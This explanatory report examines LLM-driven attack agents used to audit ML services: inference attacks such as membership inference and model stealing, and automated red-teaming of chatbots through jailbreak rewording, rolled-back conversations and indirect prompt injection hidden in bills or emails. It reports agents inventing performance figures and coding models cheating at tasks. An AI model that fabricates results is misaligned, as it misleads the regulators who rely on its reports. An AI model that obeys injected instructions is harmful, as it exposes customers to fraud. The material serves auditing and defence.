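# Automated attack agents as audit tools for regulators and third-party assessors of machine-learning services

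## What an attack test is and who would use one

In an attack test, someone plays the attacker against a machine-learning system to find out how much information it leaks or how easily it misbehaves. Researchers have run such tests for about ten years, mostly for scientific papers. An attack agent is a program, driven by a large language model, that chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the results with little or no human help. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) suggested that such agents could let auditors and regulators assess a service without being attack specialists.

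Suppose an official at a data protection authority has to judge a facial age estimation service. Websites send the service a photograph of a visitor's face and get an age back. The official wants to know whether the service leaks facts about the people whose photographs trained it, but doesn't have the model or a list of the training photographs. The official can only send images and read the answers.

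Services of this kind are now ordinary in the UK. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, software turns the photograph into a numerical representation of the face, which a model trained on faces of known ages uses to estimate an age or age range. Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans have all deployed this method. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, describes age checks "at an unprecedented scale". A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), reports more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, including checks that don't use faces.

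The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) lists police mugshots, user-submitted photographs and pictures scraped from the web among the collections available to developers of these models. It also reports complaints that some vendors do not disclose their sources. If a model was trained on mugshots, evidence that someone's photograph was among them is also evidence that the police once booked that person.

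The age service is an ML service, meaning a trained model that others use through an interface such as a chatbot or a prediction API (an address to which a program sends inputs and from which it gets outputs). The service or model under test is the target. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the provider. In the UK, the regulators for the age service are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and Ofcom for online safety. A third-party assessor is a body outside the provider that tests, audits or certifies its service. Providers also test their own services, with far better access than anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, notes that companies have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of it but often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

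The official in the example has black-box access, which means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal values. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes knowledge of the training data in the white-box category of its taxonomy of attacks, and puts a range of "gray-box" cases between white-box and black-box. Black-box services differ in how much they return. One might return only an age, and another a probability for each of five age bands, which gives a tester much more information.

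### The four inference attacks

In an inference attack, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn something about the model or its training data. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) combined four of these attacks in one toolkit and ran them against the same models. Later work on attack agents has mostly used the same four.

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a drug-dose model was trained only on data from patients with a certain disease, then knowing that a woman's record was in that data reveals that she has the disease.

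In model stealing, an attacker trains a copy of a model on the outputs it returns for chosen queries. To test the age service, the tester sends it a few thousand face images, records the outputs, and trains a new model on the pairs. A rival who does this gets the product without paying for the data or the research behind it. The attacker can also inspect the copy's internals, which makes stealing a useful step towards attacks that need white-box access.

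Attribute inference deduces a sensitive trait that the model was not built to predict. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates age from profile photos and has also picked up information about race. The tester trains a small second model to predict race from the first model's embedding, which is its numerical representation of a face. A system bought to check ages can then be used to sort customers by race. The attack needs access to embeddings, which a service that returns only an age would not provide. For *InferPilot*, a research agent that succeeds AttackPilot, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave their face test services a second address that returned embeddings.

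The same name also covers a different attack. In its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, invited organisations to try out its attack library, PANAME. The call describes an attacker who knows a person's age, sex and postcode but not their income. The attacker submits the profile with an income of €20,000, then with €80,000, and checks which version the model answers more confidently. If the attack works, the attacker learns that person's taxable income.

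The official asked about the people in the training photographs. The income attack at least targets those people. A second model that reads race from embeddings can do so for any face, including faces the age service never trained on, so its success, though worrying, doesn't answer the official's question. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) separates what a model reveals about a whole population from what it reveals about its training members beyond that. A model that has found a real correlation will expose people whose data was never used to train it, and its maker can't prevent this without making the model useless.

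Data reconstruction recovers an approximation of training records from a model. CNIL illustrates it with a face recognition system. The attacker submits an image of random noise and gets back the probability that it shows Monsieur Dupont, say 0.01%. The attacker then works out which pixels to lighten or darken to raise that probability, submits the altered image, and gets 0.05%. Repeating the process eventually produces a blurred but identifiable image of Dupont's face, even if he never published a photograph of himself.

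That procedure requires the model to have a category for Monsieur Dupont. NIST notes that attacks of this type reconstruct a representative of a category and cannot directly recover the training data. An age model's categories are age bands, so the same procedure would presumably produce a generic face of about the right age. InferPilot uses another method, which trains a separate model to reconstruct the input images from the service's answers. This method doesn't need access to the target's internals, and it produces an image for each answer rather than for each category.

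A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In experiments on image classifiers, Liu and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.821) between the success of membership inference and that of model stealing. Models that revealed more about which records were in their training data were harder to steal. An official who ran only the stealing attack could therefore be reassured about a model that is especially vulnerable to membership inference.

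### Memorisation and shadow models

Membership inference depends on a model behaving differently on records it was trained on than on records it has not seen. CNIL explains this difference as a balance between generalisation and memorisation. A model that generalises has learned what faces of a given age have in common. A model that is too complex, or that has trained too long on too few photographs, also retains particular examples, such as what CNIL calls "the precise face of individual no. 4589". This is called overfitting, and Shokri and colleagues name it as a common cause of the difference in behaviour, though not the only one.

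This is because training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on the training records. A standard measure of that error is the loss, ℓ = −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Lowering the loss on a record therefore raises the model's confidence in the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the age service gives the correct band a probability of 0.99 for one photograph and 0.60 for another. The losses are about 0.01 and 0.51, so the first photograph is the better candidate for a training record.

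The simplest attack picks a threshold τ and declares a record a member of the training set if its loss ℓ is below τ. NIST credits the method to Yeom and colleagues, who set τ at the average loss on the training records. The rule is crude, since an easy photograph of an obviously old man will get a confident answer whether or not the model has trained on it. An outsider also has no training records from which to compute the average.

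The tester can solve this problem with a shadow model, which the tester trains to imitate the target so that an attack can be tuned on known data. For the age service, the tester would collect faces with known ages (public collections hold tens of thousands) and split them in two. The tester trains the shadow model to estimate age using one half, holds out the other, and then runs all the faces through the model. Because the tester split the data, they know which faces are members (in the training data) and which are non-members. By comparing the shadow model's answers for the two groups, the tester can set a threshold or train a small attack model to tell members from non-members. The tester then sends the photograph in question to the real service and applies the threshold or attack model to its answer.

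All this assumes that the shadow model resembles the target, and much of the skill lies in choosing data and a design that make it so. Shokri and colleagues, who invented the technique, trained many shadow models for each target. They tested it on models they had built through Google's and Amazon's commercial services from 10,000 retail records each. Median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. The elaborate version may not always be worth the trouble, since a simple confidence threshold is nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow models' outputs, according to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019).

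### Red teaming

Inference attacks measure leakage, while red teamers search for inputs that make a system behave in harmful or forbidden ways. For example, they might reword a request so that a chatbot explains how to build a weapon after refusing the plain request. NIST treats attempts to bypass a developer's safeguards as a problem that has grown as generative models have become more capable, alongside the older problem of privacy.

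The two kinds of test produce different evidence. A membership test measures the share of known members and non-members that the attack sorted correctly. One confident guess about one photograph proves very little. In red teaming, a single success can be enough, because it shows that the harmful output is obtainable. But judging whether an attempt succeeded requires deciding what counts as harmful. When there are thousands of attempts, a language model, called a judge model, often does this. The results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test goals, judged successful. A membership test doesn't require this judgment, but it does require the list of who was in the training data, which the official doesn't have.

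The distinction between attack tests and red teaming is not always clear. CNIL notes that an attacker can sometimes extract training data from a generative model just by prompting it. A test for this looks like red teaming but measures a privacy leak.

### The agent and the proposal

An attack agent works in a loop of plan, action and observation. The program keeps a memory, which in InferPilot holds the original instructions and the plans and results of the last three steps. The language model uses this memory to write a plan that names one action, such as choosing a set of faces for the shadow model. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the memory as an observation, and asks the language model for the next plan. To start the agent on the age service, a user would supply the service's address, a line saying that it predicts age, and the form of its inputs and outputs.

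A fixed script could run the same attack, but it would follow the same steps in the same order with preset settings. If the service returned only an age band without probabilities, a script that measures confidence would not work. An agent can observe this and switch to an attack that needs only labels, if it has one available. Wu and colleagues write that the list of actions in InferPilot "defines available operations, not execution order". The attack code is ready-made. The language model chooses the attack, data, model design and settings, and has some ability to recover when a step fails.

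Those choices normally require a specialist, and firms that check AI systems struggle to find staff with the full range of skills, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In its audit guidance *Information security and integrity*, the ICO, a British regulator, already expects organisations to have measures against membership inference and model inversion (a form of data reconstruction). Somebody has to check whether those measures work. Wu and colleagues think that agents could let providers, auditors "and even regulators" carry out assessments "at a level comparable to human experts", starting from little more than black-box access and a description of the service.

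That proposal contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an agent can run the attack, making sensible choices and getting about the same accuracy as a specialist. This is fairly easy to test on models whose training data the tester knows, and Wu and colleagues did so on 20 services they had built themselves. The second is that a non-specialist can then reach a sound regulatory judgement. The experiments scored the attacks, and no regulator or auditor took part.

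Wu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often lack the expertise to interpret performance figures as well as to produce them. Their remedy is a plain-language report in which the agent gives the scores, explains whether they indicate a high risk and suggests defences. If the official receives a report that puts the accuracy of membership inference at 85%, they still have to ask which photographs that figure covers and how anyone knew which of them were members. A figure of 52% could mean that the service is safe or that the shadow model was badly chosen. The attack also doesn't measure whether 85% amounts to a breach of data protection law. Someone who can't check the agent's verdict may well adopt it. An agent that attacks competently but writes reports only specialists can assess would save them a lot of work, but the official would still have to find a specialist.

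## How an agent runs inference attacks on a service

The code for all four inference attacks is easy to get. Liu and colleagues packaged it as ML-Doctor and suggested that a model's owner could run it before deployment. An owner can keep the default settings because they use the same data collection, architecture (the internal layout of the model) and training settings as the target. An outsider has to guess all three, and a bad guess can make a leaky service look safe.

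Wu and colleagues built InferPilot to do the guessing. They posted it in November 2025 as AttackPilot and published it in July 2026 as InferPilot, with the same design and nearly identical results.

### The choices that defeat a non-specialist

To test the age estimation service, the official first needs a shadow dataset with a label similar to what the service predicts. A collection of face photographs may have dozens of labels but none for age. If the official also wants to try attribute inference, the photographs need a label for the sensitive trait as well. The shadow model's output format should also match the service's, since a model that sorts faces into ten age bands is a poor substitute for a service that uses five.

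The choice of architecture also matters. In model stealing, a more powerful model can capture finer detail in the target's answers, but one that differs too much from the target may imitate it less faithfully. The last choice is the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, including the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the number of training records. For membership inference, the number of records involves a trade-off. A shadow model trained on few photographs memorises them, so the tester can see clearly how a model responds to its members. With too few photographs, the shadow model stops resembling the target, and what the tester learns from it no longer applies to the target.

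Wu and colleagues give the number of possible combinations as

Σᵢ L(Dᵢ) × |M| × Πⱼ kⱼ

where L(Dᵢ) is the number of labels in the i-th candidate dataset, |M| is the number of architectures, and kⱼ is the number of values to consider for the j-th hyperparameter. The five image collections in their experiments have 47 labels between them, and they used four architectures. Suppose the official considers five values for each of four hyperparameters. That makes 47 × 4 × 5⁴ = 117,500 combinations, and trying just one of them means training a model. The formula also counts only single labels. One of the collections has 40 yes-or-no labels, which someone could combine in threes in 9,880 ways.

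A specialist would quickly rule out nearly all of these. For example, they wouldn't use pictures of ships to imitate a model that predicts age. InferPilot relies on a language model to rule out the same ones.

### A run from start to finish

The user gives the agent the service's address and a short description of what the service does. The user can also name a sensitive attribute, such as gender, to test whether the service unintentionally reveals it. The agent then runs the attacks without human intervention.

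A controller agent reads the description and decides which attacks the available access allows. If no address returns embeddings, for instance, it should leave out attribute inference. It then starts a separate agent for each attack, checks on their progress, and shuts everything down once they have all finished. Each attack agent keeps its own memory, so a failure in one attack can't interfere with the others.

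The attack agents work in a prepared environment that contains a Linux machine, ready-made scripts for every attack, and two files, one describing the available datasets and the other the available architectures. The architecture file lists only architectures that the machine's graphics processor can handle. At each step, the language model fills in a fixed form with its plan, a fact check, important information, and the next action, chosen from a list of eight, with its inputs.

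Wu and colleagues print part of a membership inference run against a service that the user had described only as "an 8-class facial attribute prediction task". It includes choosing a dataset, an architecture and the hyperparameters, and training a shadow model. With the remaining actions filled in from their documentation, a run of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent lists the files and picks a script. The action *Check Required Parameters* has a language model read the script and summarise which values it needs.
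2. *Choose Shadow Dataset* has a language model summarise the available collections and then pick one. Written guidelines tell it to prefer the same task, related concepts, the same label and the same formats. It picked CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs.
3. *Choose Attribute* selects the label. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels and none with eight classes. For such cases the guidelines recommend combining labels until the number of classes matches, and three yes-or-no labels give 2³ = 8. Wu and colleagues had made the target's eight classes in just this way, though the short description gives no hint of which three labels they used.
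4. *Choose Shadow Model Architecture* returned ResNet50, a standard image network.
5. *Set Parameters* fixes the hyperparameters. For membership inference, the guidelines say to start with a small dataset and enlarge it if necessary.
6. *Execute Script* trained the shadow model. After 50 epochs it was right on 78.28% of test images. The agent uses the same action to run the attack itself.
7. *Final Answer* writes the plain-language report and ends the run.

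The membership scripts include both a threshold method and a small neural network, and Wu and colleagues count whichever does better.

The language model writes very little code. It makes a handful of decisions for each attack, and it has a specialist's written advice for each decision.

### The test on 20 services

Wu and colleagues trained 20 models, one for each combination of five image datasets and four architectures, and made each available at a web address. The CIFAR10 and STL10 models recognise animals and vehicles. The CelebA models predict eight facial classes, the UTKFace models sort faces into five races, and the AFAD models sort them into five age bands. Every service returned a probability for each class. The face services also returned embeddings, so the agent could run four attacks on each of them and three on each of the others.

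The agent attacked each service five times, and each run was limited to 50 steps and five hours. For comparison, Wu and colleagues gave the same scripts, datasets and architectures to the agent from MLAgentBench, a benchmark for general machine-learning experiments. They also ran ML-Doctor at its default settings and labelled the result "human expert".

With GPT-4o as its language model, InferPilot completed all 100 runs. The MLAgentBench agent completed 26.3%. A run counts as complete if the agent has carried out every attack that the service allows, however well or badly the attacks worked. The attack scores, averaged over the services, were these:

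| Attack | Measure | InferPilot | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Accuracy | 0.822 | 0.832 |
| Model stealing | Accuracy of the copy at the original task | 0.520 | 0.492 |
| Attribute inference | Accuracy | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| Data reconstruction | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.05285 | 0.05133 |

A run took about 17 minutes and 27 steps on average, and cost $0.627. This covers the language model's tokens but not the graphics processor used to train the shadow models. Even so, a regulator could test many services for what a consultant charges for a morning's work.

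On the four age services, InferPilot's membership accuracy ranged from 0.872 to 0.918, against 0.879 to 0.945 for the expert baseline. InferPilot's and the expert's stolen copies both chose the right age band only about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the original services, so it's unclear whether the thefts failed or the originals were nearly as bad.

The agent's results also varied from run to run, which the averages don't show. For one CelebA service, its attribute inference averaged 0.790 with a spread of 0.137 over the five runs, while the expert baseline scored 0.891 with a spread of 0.003. On another CelebA service, its membership inference scored 0.815 ± 0.069, against 0.869 ± 0.005 for the baseline. Most services showed much smaller differences. But an official who runs the agent only once and gets a low score could have had a bad run. At 63 cents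 a run, the obvious remedy is to run the agent five times and take the highest score.

### What the parts contribute

Wu and colleagues added InferPilot's main components to the MLAgentBench agent one at a time to find out why InferPilot succeeds where a general agent fails. Splitting the work between a controller and separate attack agents raised the completion rate from 26.3% to 78.0%. The task-specific actions and their guidelines alone raised it to 64.9%, and the entry for important information alone raised it to 50.5%. With all three, it reached 100%.

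Agents that had the split but not the guidelines finished most of their runs, but the attacks were often poor because the agents chose datasets, models and settings more or less at random. On one CelebA service, their membership inference was right 19.1% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The guidelines improved attack quality a great deal. In model stealing against a race classifier, for example, they raised the copy's accuracy from 0.531 to 0.723.

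Much of InferPilot's expertise comes from its developers, who identified the critical steps by hand, turned each into an action, and wrote down what a specialist would consider at that point. This is a good way to share expertise, but the agent is strongest on attacks that someone has already broken down this way.

In a small extension, Wu and colleagues tested the agent outside that range. They gave it a basic script for an adversarial attack, which makes slight changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, and let it edit the code. The target models had been trained to resist such attacks, but the agent had no information about this. By adjusting the settings and adding a standard refinement, it cut the services' accuracy to below 10% on four of the five image collections. On the fifth, used for the age services, accuracy stayed at 36.9%, the same as with the basic script. The agent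 also tried to rewrite the script into a more advanced attack, but it failed and introduced many bugs.

The choice of language model also matters, though probably less each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every run, while GPT-4-Turbo completed between 60% and 100%, depending on the service. Two open models, Mixtral-8×22B and Llama 3.1, kept calling actions that don't exist and got stuck repeating themselves. A single action made up 88.6% of Mixtral's steps. The newer o3-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in all 20 cases. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and a current one would presumably have little trouble completing a run.

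### How the agents fail

Wu and colleagues read through the records of the MLAgentBench agent's runs and found four kinds of error.

Some of the agent's plans were bad. In one run, it announced which attacks it would prepare, then ended the assessment without carrying out any. In another, it completed three attacks and reported that it lacked instructions for the fourth, data reconstruction, although its notes listed all four as possible. The notes also listed white-box access to the model, which the services didn't offer.

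It also failed to follow instructions, for example by passing values to a script in a way its tools didn't support. And it lost track of what it was doing. It would correct a missing value, then run into the same problem several steps later.

The fourth kind is hallucination, where the language model makes something up. Sometimes it invented an action or a file location, such as a dataset at "path/to/shadow_dataset". These inventions usually do no lasting damage to an audit, because the script stops with an error that the official can see. But the agent also invented performance values when the result of an attack had dropped out of its memory.

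For a regulator, inventing results is the worst error on the list, because a made-up accuracy of 0.61 looks the same as a measured one and a non-specialist has no sense of what the figure should be. Wu and colleagues say that explicitly recording results in the entry for important information effectively mitigates the problem, but they don't say how often invented values appeared before or after the change. Anyone who knows to compare the report with the scripts' output would catch an invented value.

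One of the bad plans has a similar effect. For its shadow dataset, the agent chose the evaluation data that Wu and colleagues use to score the attack. An attack tuned on the same records used to score it may well look stronger than it is, and the final score would not show why.

Wu and colleagues also tried five techniques for hijacking InferPilot by hiding instructions in the description of the target, and none worked. They didn't test instructions hidden in the service's own replies, where a provider hoping to mislead an auditor would more naturally put them. A chatbot's replies have far more room for such instructions than the output of an image classifier that returns five numbers.

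### How near to an expert

Wu and colleagues describe InferPilot's performance as "near-expert". The figures support this only with some unusual meanings of "expert" and "service".

The expert is ML-Doctor run with its default settings, without tuning the attack to each target. Wu and colleagues explain that tuning attacks by hand for 20 services would have cost too much and been hard to standardise. The default setup includes privileged information about which collection the target's training images came from, and it copies the target's architecture and hyperparameters. This is a considerable advantage for membership inference, yet the agent came within one percentage point of the expert's result without any of this information.

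The same defaults also limit the expert in model stealing. The best way to copy a small, weak model may be to train a bigger one for longer, as InferPilot's guidelines recommend. Against the simplest CelebA model, the expert's copy used the same simple network and scored 0.353, while the agent could choose a better one and scored 0.518. That one service accounts for more than a quarter of the agent's average lead. The agent beat a default setting, and a human specialist who could also choose a bigger network might have done at least as well. Wu and colleagues say that a dedicated attacker could do better than their baseline, and they leave that comparison to future work.

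A larger problem is that the options given to the agent always included the right one. Wu and colleagues split each image collection in half, trained the targets on images from the first half and gave the agent the second. When InferPilot had to find data resembling that of a CelebA service, its list of available datasets included the other half of CelebA. The targets' four architectures were also on its list. Choosing well still takes some judgement. The MLAgentBench agent, for example, picked CIFAR10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, for an attack on a face service.

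An official wouldn't have the other half of the dataset used to train the service. The age service's vendor may have used police mugshots or its own users' photographs, and no public dataset contains the other half of those. Wu and colleagues could easily have tested how much this matters by hiding AFAD from the agent and letting it attack the age services with UTKFace, which also has age labels, but they report no such experiment. The results therefore show how well InferPilot performs with nearly ideal shadow data, but not how quickly its performance declines as the data becomes less suitable.

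The targets were also easy to attack. Each trained for 300 epochs on 5,000 images, or 3,000 for STL10, which is likely to cause memorisation. AFAD contains more than 160,000 photographs, so the age models used only about one in sixteen of the images available in their half. A vendor with a large collection that wanted accuracy on new faces would try to avoid memorisation, and membership inference against its model would probably be much less accurate than 0.82. The easy targets also make the comparison with the expert less informative, because any sensible attack will succeed against a model that leaks this much. Differences in skill would show more clearly on a model that leaks a little.

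Wu and colleagues built their own services to avoid harming real ones, so they have no results for commercial services. They tested two restrictions that a commercial service might impose, limiting the number of queries and omitting probabilities from answers, and the agent could still attack under both.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns image classifiers. The published version adds a small experiment with language models, in which the agent attacked Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B with accuracies of 75.50%, 88.75% and 77.00%. These attacks try to determine whether a given example was among those that a service's operator put in the prompt to explain a task to the model. That could matter if a hospital put real patient notes in its prompts. They do not test whether a record was in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues say that strong attacks on the training data of language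 models need more computing resources than they have.

### The report and its readers

The case that InferPilot can help regulators depends on its final report, the only part a non-specialist would see. In the November 2025 version, Wu and colleagues listed readability for non-experts as one of four design goals, along with attack performance, low cost and little need for prior knowledge. As evidence of readability, they reported that they had all read the assessment report themselves and found that it described the attack accurately and interpreted the results. They planned a more systematic evaluation with "non-expert AI practitioners".

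The July 2026 version contains neither the authors' review nor the plan, and its appendices don't include a test with readers. Five specialists in inference attacks have found the report clear, but they already know the subject. Even the planned study would have used people who work with AI. It is still unknown whether a lawyer at a data protection authority would draw the right conclusion from one of these reports.

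The agent's own conclusions may also be unreliable. *ML-Doctor* and similar tools only produce a score, while InferPilot also reports whether the score indicates a high risk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines a related use of language models in Clio, a system that groups users' chats and publishes a summary of each group. A language model rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5 so that Clio can remove the ones that expose someone. The ratings missed privacy violations, including major ones, and more powerful models did not do substantially better. Looking for personal details in a summary differs from interpreting an attack score, so this doesn't show that InferPilot's verdicts are wrong, but it suggests that someone should test them before a regulator relies on them.

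### Agents that invent attacks

Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) later had agents design new membership tests in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*. They distinguish this from AttackPilot, which is meant to match existing attacks with less engineering work.

In a membership test, the tester queries the model, then turns each answer into a score that should be higher for members. AutoMIA's agents work only on the scoring stage. One agent proposes ideas unlike anything tried before, and another modifies a promising earlier design. Other agents turn the design into code, run it on records whose membership is known and write up the results. Everything goes into a shared database that informs the next attempt. Tran and colleagues allowed 100 designs for each setting.

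The main measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The agent that modifies earlier designs picks them from the top performers with a probability proportional to |AUC − 0.5|, so a design with an AUC of 0.5 is never picked.

In one experiment on Pythia 1.4B, a small language model, the attacker saw only the text that the model generated. The best existing test counts the word sequences that the generated text shares with the real document. On scientific preprints, it had an AUC of 0.547, hardly better than guessing. The agents found a test based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, which reached 0.730. Tran and colleagues scored this test on records that the agents had not used in the search, which makes the gain more believable.

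The new test is still a weak test of any one document. When both tests are set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the new one catches 8% of members, compared with 6% for the old one.

The best test also depended on the data. Edit distance worked best for preprints and medical abstracts, and rare word sequences worked best for computer code. The best test for preprints did well on some other kinds of text but poorly on code. A regulator would therefore want a new search for each target, but the search needs records known to be in or out of the training data, and an outsider usually has none. The search also needs some expert attention. Tran and colleagues checked the winning attacks by hand, and 15–20% of the agents' designs never ran successfully.

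In Tran and colleagues' experiments on models that handle both images and text, the agents again improved on the best human design, raising AUC from 0.590 to 0.770 on a benchmark of Flickr photographs. But a classifier that looked only at the photographs, without querying the model under test, reached 0.944. The benchmark's members come from an older collection and its non-members are photographs uploaded after the start of 2024, so the two groups differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. An agent that searches for anything that separates them may find these differences in the photographs. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the scores of every method on the benchmark, including their own.

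Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a separate system, also called *AutoMIA*, that uses agents to write and refine membership tests for models that handle images and text. The agents need the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for internal audits, where the auditor may have full access. Their main experiments use the Flickr benchmark and two others, and the agents' tests often beat the human-designed ones by a wide margin.

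A stricter comparison then used 500 members and 500 non-members drawn from the same source. The best agent-written test scored an AUC of 0.723, and the best human one 0.716, so much of the earlier advantage had disappeared. In another check, the agents saw only half of the records during the search. The five best tests all did worse on the unseen half, with one falling from 0.773 to 0.663. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas against the same records will find some that work especially well on those records, so the score from the search is too high.

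### Automated attacks on real services

The term "privacy attack" also covers attacks that don't target ML services. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues built agents that collect a person's posts from a pseudonymous platform and infer sensitive facts about that person. Such agents threaten the people who post but don't help an assessor audit the age service.

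Work on coding assistants comes closer to what a regulator would need. These systems may have trained on code that accidentally contains passwords and access keys. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated way to extract these secrets from a service that returns only text. The method requests the same information in many wordings, compares the answers and trains a local model on them. The tester can inspect this local model, unlike a target in InferPilot, and uses it to generate and filter likely keys. In a test on three deployed systems, including OpenAI and Claude Code, the method recovered real credentials that the testers had masked. It follows a fixed procedure, with no agent choosing the attack, but it worked on commercial products, for which InferPilot has no results.

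With a masked credential, the testers know the right answer, but in other tests they often don't. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) describes an automated search for personal data in the output of code models. Outsiders can't establish whether a suspicious string was in a commercial model's training data, so the method looks for it on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. The search can miss things, and a repository's owner may have changed or deleted it since the model was trained. A language model removes implausible candidates, which saves a lot of work, but a person still has to check whether each remaining one is really someone's private data.

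## How agents red-team chatbots and other generative services

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes three parts of automated red teaming: an attacker model that writes the inputs, a target that answers them, and a judge model.

The age service produces no text, so suppose the official's next case is a bank's chatbot that answers customers' questions about saving and borrowing. A charity has complained that the chatbot encourages people in a crisis to do ruinous things with their money.

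### From a goal to a verdict

Petri, an open-source tool, includes a test that comes close to this complaint. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the third version, in 2026, the company handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. (Petri's own name for the attacker model is the "auditor".)

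Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* goes through the test step by step, starting with a goal written as a paragraph of plain English. In its example, the attacker model has to play someone at the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it, and see whether the target will support that person's destructive plans. The attacker model writes a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives it) and a first message. The user it plays hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada.

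The attacker model reads each of the target's replies and writes the next message, for up to 30 turns by default. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. For example, if the target urges caution, the attacker model can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The attacker model retains the whole abandoned branch, which the target can no longer see. A human tester could do the same by opening a new chat, but much more slowly.

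When the conversation ends, the judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, or on a subset the user selects, and cites numbered messages to justify its scores. The target in the example might get a 6 for unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user on its own initiative) and a 4 for concerning behaviour. The judge model also scores the test itself, including whether the scenario was plausible, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and whether the target seemed to know it was being tested. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to look at these scores first, because the others are meaningless if the test failed.

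Other tools run the same loop with different rules for what to try next. Some escalate gradually over a conversation. Others write several versions of a request, drop the least promising and develop the rest. Many return the judge model's score to the attacker model after every attempt, so the search keeps high-scoring inputs. This approach needs far fewer attempts, but it also favours inputs that exploit the judge model's mistakes.

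Recommendations differ on which model should attack. Srivastava and colleagues prefer older models because newer ones often refuse to write harmful inputs. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends a strong reasoning model and calls a weak attacker the most common cause of disappointing audits. They may have different tests in mind, since playing a troubled customer takes more skill than demanding instructions for a weapon and requires less willingness to misbehave. Both recommend making the judge model as capable as possible.

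### When the service can act

Now suppose the bank lets its chatbot pay bills. The chatbot could then do harm that its replies don't show. For example, it could send money to a criminal and tell the customer that it has paid the electricity bill. To catch this, the tester needs a record of the chatbot's tool calls (its requests to other software), including details such as the amount and the recipient.

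Attackers can also use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the chatbot will read while doing a legitimate job, such as a bill or an email. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, mention EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could make the assistant retrieve confidential company information and send it out. The attack doesn't require a mistake by the user, who may never notice it.

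Zhu and Yang built a red-teaming tool, TrajRed, for this kind of attack. The tester gives it a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, and an attacker's goal, such as moving money to the attacker's account. The tester also lists the tool calls that would achieve that goal. A language model writes text to hide in the bill, the chatbot carries out the task in a simulated bank, and TrajRed measures how far the chatbot got toward the attacker's goal. Under a plain success rate, a chatbot that prepared the fraudulent transfer but never confirmed it scores the same as one that ignored the hidden text. TrajRed uses the partial progress to write better attacks. In simulated office tasks on the messaging service Slack, it had a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automatic method.

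Zhu and Yang also warn that a weak model may look safe because it can't finish the harmful task. An official comparing two banks' chatbots would therefore need to know how well each does its ordinary work.

Many tests of this kind don't use real tools. In a standard Petri test, the attacker model invents the tools and their results, so no money can move. This is cheap and safe, and it shows whether the tested model would try to make the transfer, but not whether the bank's payment system would have blocked it. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on to Petri, comes closer to testing a real service. It tests three coding assistants inside their own software, with their real system prompts and tool definitions, but the attacker model still invents most of the results.

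Invented surroundings can also reveal that an interaction is a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri transcripts pass for real use. When they gave the attacker model real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tests checked whether coding models cheat at their tasks, and the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests, at least for this behaviour.

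Conversation also tests only part of a service that can take actions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, divides such a service into four layers that need different evidence. The bank might have left a server open to anyone, which a scanner can detect by checking it against a list of known faults. Its payment tool might contain a programming error, which testers usually have to read the code to find. The chatbot might disclose confidential instructions, which a tester can discover only by talking to it. And the underlying model might comply with dangerous requests, in which case testers need many attacks to estimate how often it does. A red-teaming agent that only chats can help with the last two.

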